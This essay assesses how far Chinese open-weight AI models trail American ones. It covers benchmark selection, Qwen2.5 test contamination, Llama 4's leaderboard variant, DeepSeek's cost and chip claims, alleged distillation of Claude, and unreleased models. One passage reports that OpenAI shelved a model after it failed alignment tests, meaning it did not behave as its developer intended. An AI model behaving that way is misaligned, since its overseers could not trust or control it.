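Outsiders who tested the kinds of work on Moonshot's list mostly agreed that K3 was near the top. Artificial Analysis's index gave a fairly similar result, but scaling01 notes that agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of it, so its emphasis was much the same as Moonshot's. The large shortfalls were in areas that Moonshot had left out, including FrontierMath and hacking. In the joint test that CAISI ran with Britain, K3 scored less than half the American average on hacking.

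None of these results shows that Moonshot published a false score, but the scores it listed were a poor measure of K3's overall ability. By scaling01's estimates, K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's index but about five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

scaling01 was writing in the first days after launch, before Moonshot published the weights, so testers could have found the same kind of gaps in a closed model's list.

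### Memorized questions in Qwen2.5

Contamination is more difficult to detect than a selective list, and here the weights helped much more.

In 2025 several groups of researchers found unexpected results with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Developers often improve a model's mathematics by having it attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues instead rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, still rose by more than 20 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Other models, such as Meta's Llama, gained little or nothing.

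Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), suspected that Qwen had already seen the problems in MATH-500. They gave the model the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer in 53.6%, despite the missing text. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

To check whether Qwen was just good at guessing how mathematics problems end, the researchers repeated the test on problems that had appeared after Qwen2.5's release. The share it completed exactly fell to zero. They also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards reliably improved Qwen's score.

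This is strong evidence that the questions were in Qwen's training data, so a high MATH-500 score from Qwen2.5 is a poor guide to how well the model would do on new problems. It doesn't show that Alibaba included the questions on purpose, because MATH-500 has been online for years and copies of its problems are all over the web. It also doesn't show how many points the model gained from memory, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized.

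The discovery of contamination began when researchers retrained the model, which they could do freely because they had the weights. Even so, the discovery took until July 2025, about ten months after the release. People can look for contamination when they have the weights, but someone still has to think of the right experiment.

Researchers can find some contamination in closed models too. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu used OpenAI's hosted service to give GPT-4 the beginnings of passages from public datasets. They concluded from its completions that it had seen material from three of those datasets. But they couldn't test GPT-4 by retraining it with random rewards. A developer can also block a model from repeating memorized text without removing that text's effect on the model's scores.

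### Llama 4: the ranked version and the released version

Llama 4, from the American company Meta, is the clearest case of a misleading score for an open-weight model. On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, which put it in second place. Meta noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and did not release.

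Users soon noticed that the version on the leaderboard wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the version they had downloaded did not. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and added the released version to the ranking, where it came in at about 32nd.

Meta denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

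The Llama 4 release suggests that the prospect of outside checks is only a limited deterrent to inflated scores. Meta published the weights on the same day as the score and still advertised a ranking that the released model couldn't match. The weights made the misleading claim easy to expose, and exposing it took about a week.

The leaderboard is partly to blame. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before Llama 4 came out. A company that tests 27 versions and publishes the best score will look better than it is, even if all 27 are equally good, because some will be lucky in the votes. Closed developers such as Google could also test versions privately.

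### Do open developers exaggerate more?

Most of the cases above involve open-weight models, but counting exposed exaggerations is a poor way to compare the honesty of open and closed developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group makes 100 claims and inflates 30 of them, and that testers catch 80% of the inflated claims about open models and 40% of those about closed ones. The public would hear of 24 exaggerations by open developers and 12 by closed ones, although the two groups were equally dishonest.

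The choice of which developers to check adds to the imbalance. The Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 compare the developers' claims with its own measurements, but they include American models only as reference points and don't check OpenAI's or Anthropic's advertised scores in the same way. A fair comparison would run the same held-out tests on models from both countries and compare the results with the claims their developers made at launch. None of the evidence here comes from such a study.

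Closed developers have made claims that outsiders couldn't reproduce. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath. When the public version came out in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had developed the benchmark, measured about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the public o3 was not the same model it had tested in December. Much as with Llama 4, the higher score was real but belonged to a version customers couldn't get.

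The evidence fits the view that open and closed developers both choose flattering comparisons, and that open developers get caught sooner and more thoroughly. It gives little reason to think that open developers exaggerate more. The difference in detection is probably modest for closed models that anyone can use through a service, since testers found the gaps in Kimi K3's list that way. It is much larger for unreleased models. Meta's ranking lasted about a week once people had the weights, while OpenAI's figure for o3 stood for four months because customers had no model to test.

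## What released weights leave unproven

Tests of Kimi K3 show what the model can do, but they are much weaker evidence of whether China could build a similar model without foreign help, or of what that would cost. Foreign governments care about this because it affects what they should expect next. A country that depends on smuggled chips, or on training with a rival's model outputs, could fall behind if it lost access to them.

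### What DeepSeek's cost figures cover

DeepSeek's best-known figure is the $5.576 million it gave as the cost of training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It says the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed price of $30,000 per chip.

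The $294,000 cost that DeepSeek reported for R1 covers even less. The figure first appeared in September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek's longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down the figure.

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| H800 hours counted | 2,664,000 for the main training, 119,000 for handling longer texts, 5,000 for final tuning | 101,000 for a first version called R1-Zero, 5,000 for making training examples, 41,000 for R1 itself |
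| Total hours | 2,788,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.576 million | $294,000 |
| Computing left out | Earlier research and trial runs | The V3 base model that R1 started from, and preparatory work on a smaller model with older A100 chips |

The two figures add up to about $5.9 million, but this still isn't the cost of producing R1 from nothing. R1 started from V3's base model, and V3's final tuning used reasoning examples from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek counted for that tuning can hardly include training the model that supplied the examples, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

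Outsiders can check part of this arithmetic. Training takes about three times as many operations as running a model, or about six per active parameter for each token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The training computation, spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly a third of an H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. A well-run cluster can reach this speed, so the reported hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas and predicted a similar figure, about 2.5 million hours. It predicted a cost of only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed cheaper computing.

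But only one of the two numbers in the calculation, V3's parameter count, can be checked from the weights. The other, 14.8 trillion training tokens, is DeepSeek's own figure. If DeepSeek had used 30 trillion, training would have taken about twice as much computing, but the files would be the same size. A researcher could estimate the amount of training data by comparing V3's predictions of new text with those of models whose training history is known. The estimate would be rough, because better data or better methods can have the same effect as more data.

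The weights contain even less information about work DeepSeek threw away. If it had spent nine hours on failed runs and experiments for every hour of the final run, the whole project would have cost about $56 million at the same rental price, and the published model would be identical. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. Some of that spread probably comes from disagreement about which costs to include, but nobody outside DeepSeek has the accounts to settle the rest.

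A company that already had DeepSeek's methods and data might repeat the final training run for about $5.6 million. But a government trying to predict how many Chinese laboratories could produce the next advance needs to know the cost of finding the methods, which DeepSeek left out.

### Can weights reveal the chips that trained them?

Hardware claims used to rest almost entirely on what companies and officials said. For R1, Nvidia backed up part of DeepSeek's account by confirming that it had delivered the H800s before American export restrictions took effect.

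DeepSeek V4 is more contentious. In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model, presumably V4, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official thought the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of them. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* adds that the official also expected DeepSeek to claim it had used Huawei chips.

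This was weak evidence. The official was anonymous and wouldn't say how the government knew. The prediction that DeepSeek would remove the signs also made the accusation hard to disprove, since finding no trace of Blackwell in the model would fit it equally well. Nvidia declined to comment. Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington objecting to the "expansive use of export controls".

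In November 2026 Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a study of the weights themselves. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking starting values. The exact values depend on the settings and on the type of chip that generates them, presumably because different types divide up the work differently. Training changes the values, but traces of the originals can survive. DePue recovered these traces from published models and searched for the combination of chip and settings that would reproduce them.

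Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation of chips. This is the expected result if the method works, because DeepSeek had said it used H800s, which are Hopper chips, for V3 and R1. DePue also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for Kimi K3 and V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4.

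The study is much better evidence than the official's statement because skeptics can download the same files and repeat the analysis. It also shows that weights can reveal things their developers hadn't announced. But DePue acknowledges that the fingerprint shows which chip created the starting values and only "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell did the training. A company could create the values on one machine and train the model on another. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but now that the method is public, a company with something to hide could do it deliberately.

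The fingerprint also can't show how many Blackwell chips a company had, where they were or how it got them. A Chinese company might have used chips in a foreign data center rather than smuggled ones.

Liang Wenfeng may have come close to confirming part of the accusation. According to leaked minutes of a four-hour investor meeting, discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he said that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Such admissions are usually more believable than boasts, but this one was also reassuring to investors, who were worried about DeepSeek's chip supply. The remark also doesn't identify which model the chips trained.

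People sometimes cite work with Huawei's Ascend chips as evidence that China can manage without Nvidia. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had carried out further training on a DeepSeek model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The Huawei-led team started from weights that DeepSeek had already trained, so the result shows that Huawei's chips can do the later stages of training on a very large model, but not which chips DeepSeek used for the first and far more expensive stage.

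DeepSeek's plans suggest that it had not yet made that move. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the plan as extending the partnership with Huawei from running models to training them in full. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, and investors asked more about training on Chinese chips than about anything else. If DeepSeek releases V5 and says it was trained on Huawei chips, outsiders may be able to test the claim with a method like DePue's.

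If Chinese companies have Blackwell chips, they can use them regardless of American law, so their models are still evidence of what China can do now. But the models are weaker evidence of what China could build if the chips stopped coming.

### Distillation: the accusations

China may also depend on American models through distillation. A developer can use a stronger model to produce answers for training its own model, grade that model's work, or write new tasks for it to practice on.

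On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers that spread requests across many accounts.

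| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it was allegedly after | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronized traffic, and request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, computer use, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
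| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Request data, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, but Anthropic says it had already linked the accounts to MiniMax.

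Other Americans have made similar accusations. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes a memo, sent to a congressional committee eleven days earlier, in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. After K3 came out, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training the model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable and having access to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 systems.

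Outsiders can't check most of this, because the evidence is in the companies' records. Anthropic described its evidence but kept the underlying logs private, perhaps with good reason, since the next distiller could learn from them what to avoid. Anthropic is also an interested party, because it competes with all three laboratories and used the accusation to argue for export controls. Still, a specific accusation against named companies would be risky to invent, and OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek makes invention less likely. There is less reason to accept Anthropic's further claim that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took. Anthropic can tell from account records that someone asked Claude millions of questions, but not how much better the resulting model became.

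### How the laboratories and other researchers answer

The three laboratories don't appear to have answered Anthropic's figures in detail. In documents published with the peer-reviewed R1 paper, DeepSeek had partly answered an earlier suspicion that it had trained on OpenAI's outputs. It wrote that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not included those answers intentionally.

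This is a believable account of how a model could pick up traces of a rival without anyone planning it. But it covers only the base model, while Anthropic's accusation is mainly about material useful for later training. It also doesn't cover anything DeepSeek did after 2025.

Other researchers accept that distillation happens but doubt that it explains much. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that Elon Musk testified in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", including his own to some extent. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were far fewer than the other two laboratories' totals, yet its models are among China's best. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek may have done little more than is normal in the industry.

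150,000 exchanges is a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens in a model's main training. But DeepSeek built R1 partly with a carefully selected set of about 805,000 examples, and 150,000 would be almost a fifth of that. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are more than four times the size of R1's set, and MiniMax's are about sixteen times. Not every exchange would have become a training example, since some were requests for Claude to grade answers. The numbers are still large enough to affect the stage of training that turns a base model into a good reasoner or coder.

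DeepSeek has itself shown that distillation can work well. It used those 805,000 examples to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and Guo and colleagues report that the distilled models reasoned better than Alibaba's and Meta's own tuned versions. The teacher was much larger than its students, so this is only limited evidence about whether distillation can bring a very large model close to the frontier.

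The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak hacking scores fit the claim that it was distilled from Claude, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions. A laboratory that copied Claude would learn a lot about coding but little about breaking into systems. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot, which was selling K3 to developers, didn't spend much effort on hacking.

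A later result also counts somewhat against it. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and three months later a version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. If Claude's filters kept hacking skills out of K3, Moonshot evidently found another way to teach them to K3.1 Pro. It may have used another model's outputs, but it can't have got those skills just by asking Claude through the ordinary service, unless the filters failed.

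Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that researchers disagree about the recent accusations. Some doubt them because of the timing and the limits of the technique, while others have found evidence for them. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, argues that if the accusations hold, open models are largely "hitchhiking" on what closed companies spent. This matters for cost as well as credit, because the teacher model's developer paid part of the expense of a distilled model, and that part never appears in the student developer's accounts.

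### What a test of the weights could settle

A researcher with the weights could measure how likely K3 is to produce Claude's exact answers to a set of unusual questions, and compare this with how likely it is to produce other models' answers. If K3 were much more likely to produce Claude's wording, especially Claude's mistakes, that would be good evidence that it had learned from Claude.

Even a test clearly showing that K3 was trained on Claude's answers could have an innocent explanation. People post Claude's answers online, and a laboratory that collects web pages will collect some of them. The weights don't show whether an answer came from a public page or a fraudulent account. A negative result wouldn't clear Moonshot either, because the company could have rewritten the answers before using them, or used Claude only to grade K3's work.

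Measuring how much distillation contributed is harder still. The obvious experiment is to train the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and compare the results, but only Moonshot has the data to do this for K3. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study the general question. Open weights would help, because CAISI could train a published base model on Claude's outputs, with Anthropic's permission, and measure how much it improved. That would show how much distillation could have helped a Chinese laboratory, but the actual benefit would remain unknown.

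A partly distilled model probably performs better than one its makers could have built alone. The difference may be small, because a laboratory still has to train a strong base model and get an enormous system to work, and it can't do either just by querying Claude. Few American companies would meet the standard of working alone either, since they use published research from everywhere, including China, and, if Musk is right, each other's outputs. Relying on a rival's best model also matters for forecasts, because a laboratory that learns from the leader can catch up quickly and then find it hard to overtake it. Its progress may also slow if the leader finds a way to block its access. An observer couldn't tell from K3's scores alone whether to expect this.

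### The version of Kimi that Moonshot kept

Costs, chips and distillation are all reasons a released model might make a country look more capable than it is. Developers can also hold something back, which makes the country look less capable than it is.

Moonshot did this openly with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, amid growing fear about AI hacking, it announced that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of the version it planned to publish, and also trained a version without those cuts. On Moonshot's in-house test, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the public one solved 81%.

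The model whose weights Moonshot published in November was therefore not its best at hacking. The weights set a minimum for Moonshot's ability, which would have been the same if Moonshot had kept ten stronger models private.

The same reasoning applies to a country. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the scores of all the models that a country's developers have released, and B is the score of the best model that anyone in the country has, then:

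B ≥ max(R₁, R₂, …)

A new release can raise the right-hand side but never lower it, and no release puts an upper limit on B. A country's minimum on each test comes from its highest-scoring release, which may not be its most famous one. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, above the public K3.1 Pro. So China's minimum on that test was already 85.7%, and the unfiltered Kimi would raise it by less than five points.

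Moonshot wrote and ran the test that produced all these scores. Outsiders can run other hacking tests on the public versions of K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash, but they have only Moonshot's word that the unfiltered version exists. Moonshot had some reason to exaggerate, since a high score for the version it held back makes the company look capable and responsible.

The argument holds even if the 90.5% figure is not exact. If Moonshot had not mentioned a second version, nobody could have discovered it by examining the published files.

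Released weights show the minimum capability a country has, but they don't show that it could have built the model without using American chips or training on the outputs of American models.

### Liang's assurance to investors

Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek would not keep a better model for itself. If outsiders could rely on this, they could treat DeepSeek's best public model as roughly its best model, and its releases would provide an estimate of its capability instead of only a minimum.

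There are reasons to think he meant it. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under a license that lets anyone use them freely. It reads the leaked minutes as showing that he assumes future AI systems will be open and expects the United States to stay ahead for now. It would be strange to tell investors this if DeepSeek secretly had a model that had overtaken the American ones.

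But Liang could easily have given this assurance even if it were false, and outsiders can't search DeepSeek's servers to check it. He would also face few consequences for breaking it, since a model that DeepSeek kept secret would leave the same public record as a model that didn't exist.

Liang's statement is also vague about time. Every developer has a better model than its public one in the weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and Liang can't have meant that DeepSeek would be an exception. He might also change his mind, as Yang Zhilin did in the other direction when Moonshot began to publish its weights. DeepSeek's record of releases makes it more plausible that the assurance describes its policy, but each release proves only that DeepSeek didn't keep that model private.

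## Comparing the two countries when the best American systems are closed or unreleased

Published comparisons of American and Chinese AI nearly always use public models, because outsiders can test them. They measure a public gap, meaning how long ago the best public American model reached the level that the best public Chinese model has now. A government usually wants to know the true gap, which takes in the models that companies have kept to themselves:

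true gap = public gap + American hidden lead − Chinese hidden lead

A country's hidden lead is how far its best unreleased model is ahead of its best public one, in months.

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model on December 1 that matches an American model released on August 1. The public gap is 4 months. If the American company finished its model 3 months before releasing it and the Chinese company finished 1 month before, the American company had this ability on May 1 and the Chinese company on November 1. The true gap is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. If the American company instead waited 1 month and the Chinese company 3, the true gap would be 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 months.

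The gap between the two countries' released models matches the real gap only if their unreleased models are equally far ahead of the released ones. Those leads can be large, since if one company in each country waited a year before releasing anything, the delays would cancel out.

In this example, only the wait before the August release matters, because a stronger American model kept secret on December 1 doesn't change how long ago the Americans first had the ability that China has now. The secret model does affect how long China will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 calls these two lengths of time the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and in July 2026 estimated both for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. The backward-looking gap was about five months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview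 around March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. That forecast is much less certain than the backward-looking estimate.

### Estimates of the public gap

Estimates published in 2026 of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones range from about six weeks to eight months. The longest is CAISI's May estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By July, CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 implied a shorter lag. CAISI found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

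AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. The British institute tested two Chinese models on 70 short tasks and several long simulated attacks, then looked for closed models that had done about as well.

The other estimates come from private groups. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of the tests themselves for *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, which they wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, summarizes a report from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. That report uses time horizons measured by the testing group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human,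 that the model completes with 50% success. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source | Models compared | Tests | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and public American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | Ability scores over time | About 8 months |
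| May 29 | Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and best closed models | Epoch AI's index | Average since January | 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking | Nearest closed model in performance | 4 to 7 months |
| August 21 | Cloutier and colleagues | Open-weight models and the first closed model of each era | Different benchmarks for each era | Time taken to catch up | Halved with each era |
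| September 15 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed models | METR's time horizons | Fitted trend | About 4.4 months |
| December 3 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | Days since a closed model first reached the score | 93 days |

SemiAnalysis's result isn't directly comparable with the rest. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), in each of which a closed developer jumps ahead and others work out how it did so. They found that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. But closed developers may have released several better models by then, so imitation can speed up while the lag behind the newest model stays the same.

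### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of tests, as the two-month and eight-month figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, V4 matched a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had itself been below the hacking frontier. V4's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside the range in AISI's headline.

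Two indexes from the same company can give different estimates of how far a model lags. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the first public model to score higher than Kimi K3 was Fable 5, released 37 days before K3. Raschka used the company's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and found K3 to be 95 days behind. Of the 58-day difference, 11 days are because Raschka counted from the release of the weights instead of the launch, and the other 47 come from the choice of index.

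Two models with the same overall score can also differ greatly on a particular kind of work. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. But Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gave both models 60 coding tasks that call for the judgment of a senior engineer, such as spotting hidden risks in an unfamiliar system. Fable 5.1 scored 32.2% and K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%.

Some estimates compare open models with closed ones, and others compare China with the United States. After K3's launch, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that one of these gaps had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The distinction matters because Epoch AI's estimates of the two gaps differ. It found that open models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023,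 with a range of four to 14 months. The difference is partly due to the longer period, because many of the best open models in 2023 and 2024 were American, and Chinese models trailed both those and the closed models.

Comparing only open models reverses the result. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the public frontier and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The United States was therefore about three months ahead if hosted models are included, and China was about three months ahead if only downloadable models are counted. Anyone who accepts only weights as evidence would have to conclude that China leads, which almost none of the people making these estimates believe.

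The starting date makes a smaller difference. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot launched it as a service on October 23, and 64 days when the weights came out on November 4. The October date is better for judging what China could do, because outsiders could already test the model, while the November date shows when anyone could run it without Moonshot's permission.

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These percentages don't translate into months. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a difference of about 8% for a lag of 93 days.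 On a test that nearly every recent model passes, a lag of a year might amount to only 2 or 3%.

### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 64 to 93 days behind

Neither K3.1 Pro nor its score changed between November 4 and December 3. Fable 5.1 had reached that score on September 1, and by December 3 another 29 days had passed:

64 + 29 = 93

A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. People who write about the lag in the week of a big Chinese release therefore see it at its smallest. In July, less than a week after K3's launch, the press was describing an American lead of weeks.

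An average over the whole cycle is fairer. If a country's best model is L months behind when it comes out, and the next one follows T months later, the lag rises from L to L + T and averages:

L + T/2

If each new model starts 2 months behind and one comes out every 6 months, the lag would range from 2 to 8 months and average 5. Two commentators could correctly report lags of 2 and 8 months, depending on when they measured. The lag varies less in practice because several Chinese companies release strong models at different times.

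### What American companies have held back

Mythos Preview is the best-documented American case. Anthropic employees could use it from February 24, 2026, according to its system card (Anthropic's report on the model's testing), which scaling01 cites. Anthropic gave selected organizations access on April 7 and released Fable 5, a public model of about the same strength, on June 9. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index and gives Fable 5 a score of 160. Anthropic's staff thus had a model this strong 105 days before the public did.

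The wait for the country as a whole was shorter because OpenAI released a comparable model first. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23, a score of 159.35, well within the margin of error for Mythos. By that measure, the American hidden lead was about two months. Both figures are rough because scaling01 had to convert Mythos's score from Anthropic's own version of the index and isn't certain that the February model was the one Anthropic announced in April.

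The size of the hidden lead also varied by skill. In results CAISI published in July, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting software flaws, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5. The two were almost level on the private coding test PortBench, at 80.1% and 78.0%, and GPT-5.5 scored higher on CAISI's other set of hacking challenges, 70.5% to 65.6%. Compared with what OpenAI was already selling, then, Anthropic was withholding a large advantage in one dangerous skill and very little in ordinary programming.

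OpenAI's October proofs also came from an unreleased model, and they are hard to convert into a lead in months. Someone could give the same 4,000 problems to each new public model and see when one solves as many, but by then the published solutions might be in its training data. Epoch AI has a similar difficulty with Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which it lists in its table as unreleased and without a score.

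We can learn less from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported the decision on September 28, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. OpenAI evidently had a nearly finished flagship that the public never used. Without independent test scores, outsiders can't tell whether it was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI has since written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, which would tend to lengthen its hidden lead.

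The American government can also delay releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. If a company grants the full 30 days, its public models lag its best one by at least a month. The government can also force a company to withdraw models it has already released, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's two most advanced models from June 12 to July 1. For those 19 days, the models available to foreign customers understated American capability, which had not fallen.

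### What Chinese companies have held back

There is much less evidence on Chinese companies. The date Moonshot's staff first used K3 does not seem to be public, and no government has published tests of an unreleased Chinese model, as CAISI did for Mythos Preview. The clearest known case of an unreleased Chinese model is the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot itself disclosed.

The forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* shows how much people have to guess. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a public gap of about two months. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot "likely" released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, so the true gap might be about six months. This estimate follows the formula, but only the American date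 is documented.

Chinese companies sometimes delay releases. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026), a short item on an obscure website, listed six models that several developers were holding back in early April. Each company said it was still refining its model and would publish it eventually. The delay may have concerned only the weights. Epoch AI's table shows that customers could already use one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, through a hosted service. A model that outsiders can use this way belongs in the public gap, whether or not its weights are released. The table also dates Z.ai's GLM-5.1, another model on the list, to April 7, so that delay can't have lasted long.

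News from late November suggests that at least two Chinese companies had little unreleased capability. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the company hadn't finished training it and might not release it until 2027. The report also suggests that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027. A company still training its next flagship can't have been withholding the finished model for months, although a partly trained model may already be better than the one on sale.

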